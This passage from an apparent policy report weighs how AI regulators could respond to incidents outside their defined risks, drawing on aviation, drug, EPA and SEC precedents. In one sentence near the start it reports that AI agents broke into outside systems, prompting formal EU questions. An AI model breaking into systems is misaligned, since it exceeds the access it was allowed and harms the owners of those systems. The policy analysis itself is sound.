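None of the three state laws requires officials to review the law's list of harms after an incident, though officials have sometimes chosen to do something similar. Newsom ordered his second study after a series of alarming incidents, and the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions after their agents broke into outside systems. Both responses were quick, but the incidents were already in the news. Automatic review would matter more for an incident that only the regulator knows about.

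In January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew off one of them in flight. Its rules let it act on any "unsafe condition" in an aircraft, so it didn't need a rule that specifically covered loose panels. An AI regulator with a fixed definition of catastrophic risk might receive an equally clear report of a danger outside that definition and have no power to respond.

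ARI's blueprint comes closest to the aviation model. An incident or a whistleblower's report could trigger an examination of the company, and examiners would have to immediately report any imminent danger that neither the standards nor the company's framework addressed. The government could then stop the activity for 72 hours, or longer if it asked a court for an extension within that time. The regulator could also add new kinds of risk to the standards. Automated research would be one of the five initial kinds, along with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

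The regulator could not remove any of the five by itself. This protects the list from a hostile administration, but it would also keep mistakes in place. Governments had to narrow the 2013 definition of intrusion software, for example. The blueprint allows looser technical standards only if the public is no less safe. That condition would probably have permitted the correction, but opponents could have argued for years about whether it was met.

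A trigger also needs a threshold, because if every report started a formal review, the regulator would have little time for other work. One option is to require a review when an incident involves a kind of harm outside the current definition, or when three companies report similar near misses within a year. The exact numbers matter less than having someone other than the companies decide whether a report meets the threshold.

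### Temporary rules followed by comment

This combination has a long and mixed record. New York stopped automatic increases in check-cashing fees with emergency rules, then worked out a permanent system. But federal agencies never replaced most of the interim final rules in the analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. OSHA's first exposure limits were also meant as a quick start, and most are still in force after 55 years.

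An expiry date avoids that, but drug law shows that a temporary rule can need repeated extensions. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used its temporary power to ban all drugs closely related to fentanyl for two years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent only in July 2025. The ban protected the public while legislators argued, but they took more than seven years to make a decision that nearly everyone expected. An AI agency with a similar power to add a harm for two years might need as many extensions, and companies would not know whether to invest in a permanent response.

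DIGIT could try a small version with automated research. After an incident, it could require quarterly figures under an emergency rule lasting up to 90 days, and propose the permanent rule in the first week. Ninety days would cover the 60-day comment period but leave little time to answer the comments, so DIGIT would probably have to renew the emergency rule once. If the questions turned out to be bad, DIGIT could use the answers it had received to write better ones.

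### A duty to answer a study's findings

Congress has already imposed such a duty in the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to explain any important difference between a limit it proposes and its scientific committee's advice. In 2006, the EPA kept its yearly limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic meter, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. An appeals court sent the limit back in 2009 because the EPA had not adequately explained how it protected health. The agency lowered it to 12 in 2012. The court was able to review the EPA's explanation, but the change still took six years.

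A weaker version applies to the Securities and Exchange Commission. By law, the SEC must publicly assess each recommendation from its Investor Advisory Committee and state what it will do, but it need not act. The committee has recommended that companies report, where material, how they deploy AI and how it affects their internal operations (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, rebuffed a preliminary version in December 2025, arguing that existing rules already require companies to report anything material (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies*, 2025).

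Atkins gave a reason that other people can test. If a developer's filings to investors did not mention a large increase in automated research, critics could ask whether the company had judged it immaterial or ignored the rule. But the SEC's rules are meant to protect investors, so a change that was good for profits and bad for safety might appear in a filing only as good news. A private company might not have to file at all.

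The two examples differ mostly in what happens after a poor answer. The EPA had to defend its explanation in court under a law that required it to protect health. The SEC's law leaves it free to reject its committee's advice. A state could choose something in between, such as requiring its AI regulator to answer each finding within 90 days and hold a public hearing if it rejected one.

Legislators are harder to bind, since they can repeal any duty they impose on themselves. One way around this is to have them run the study. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), the Center for American Progress proposed a committee from both chambers of Congress, mainly because of automated research. The committee's members could question companies, hear classified evidence and then introduce a bill themselves. They would still need to persuade the rest of Congress and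 the president, but they could act without waiting to read someone else's report.
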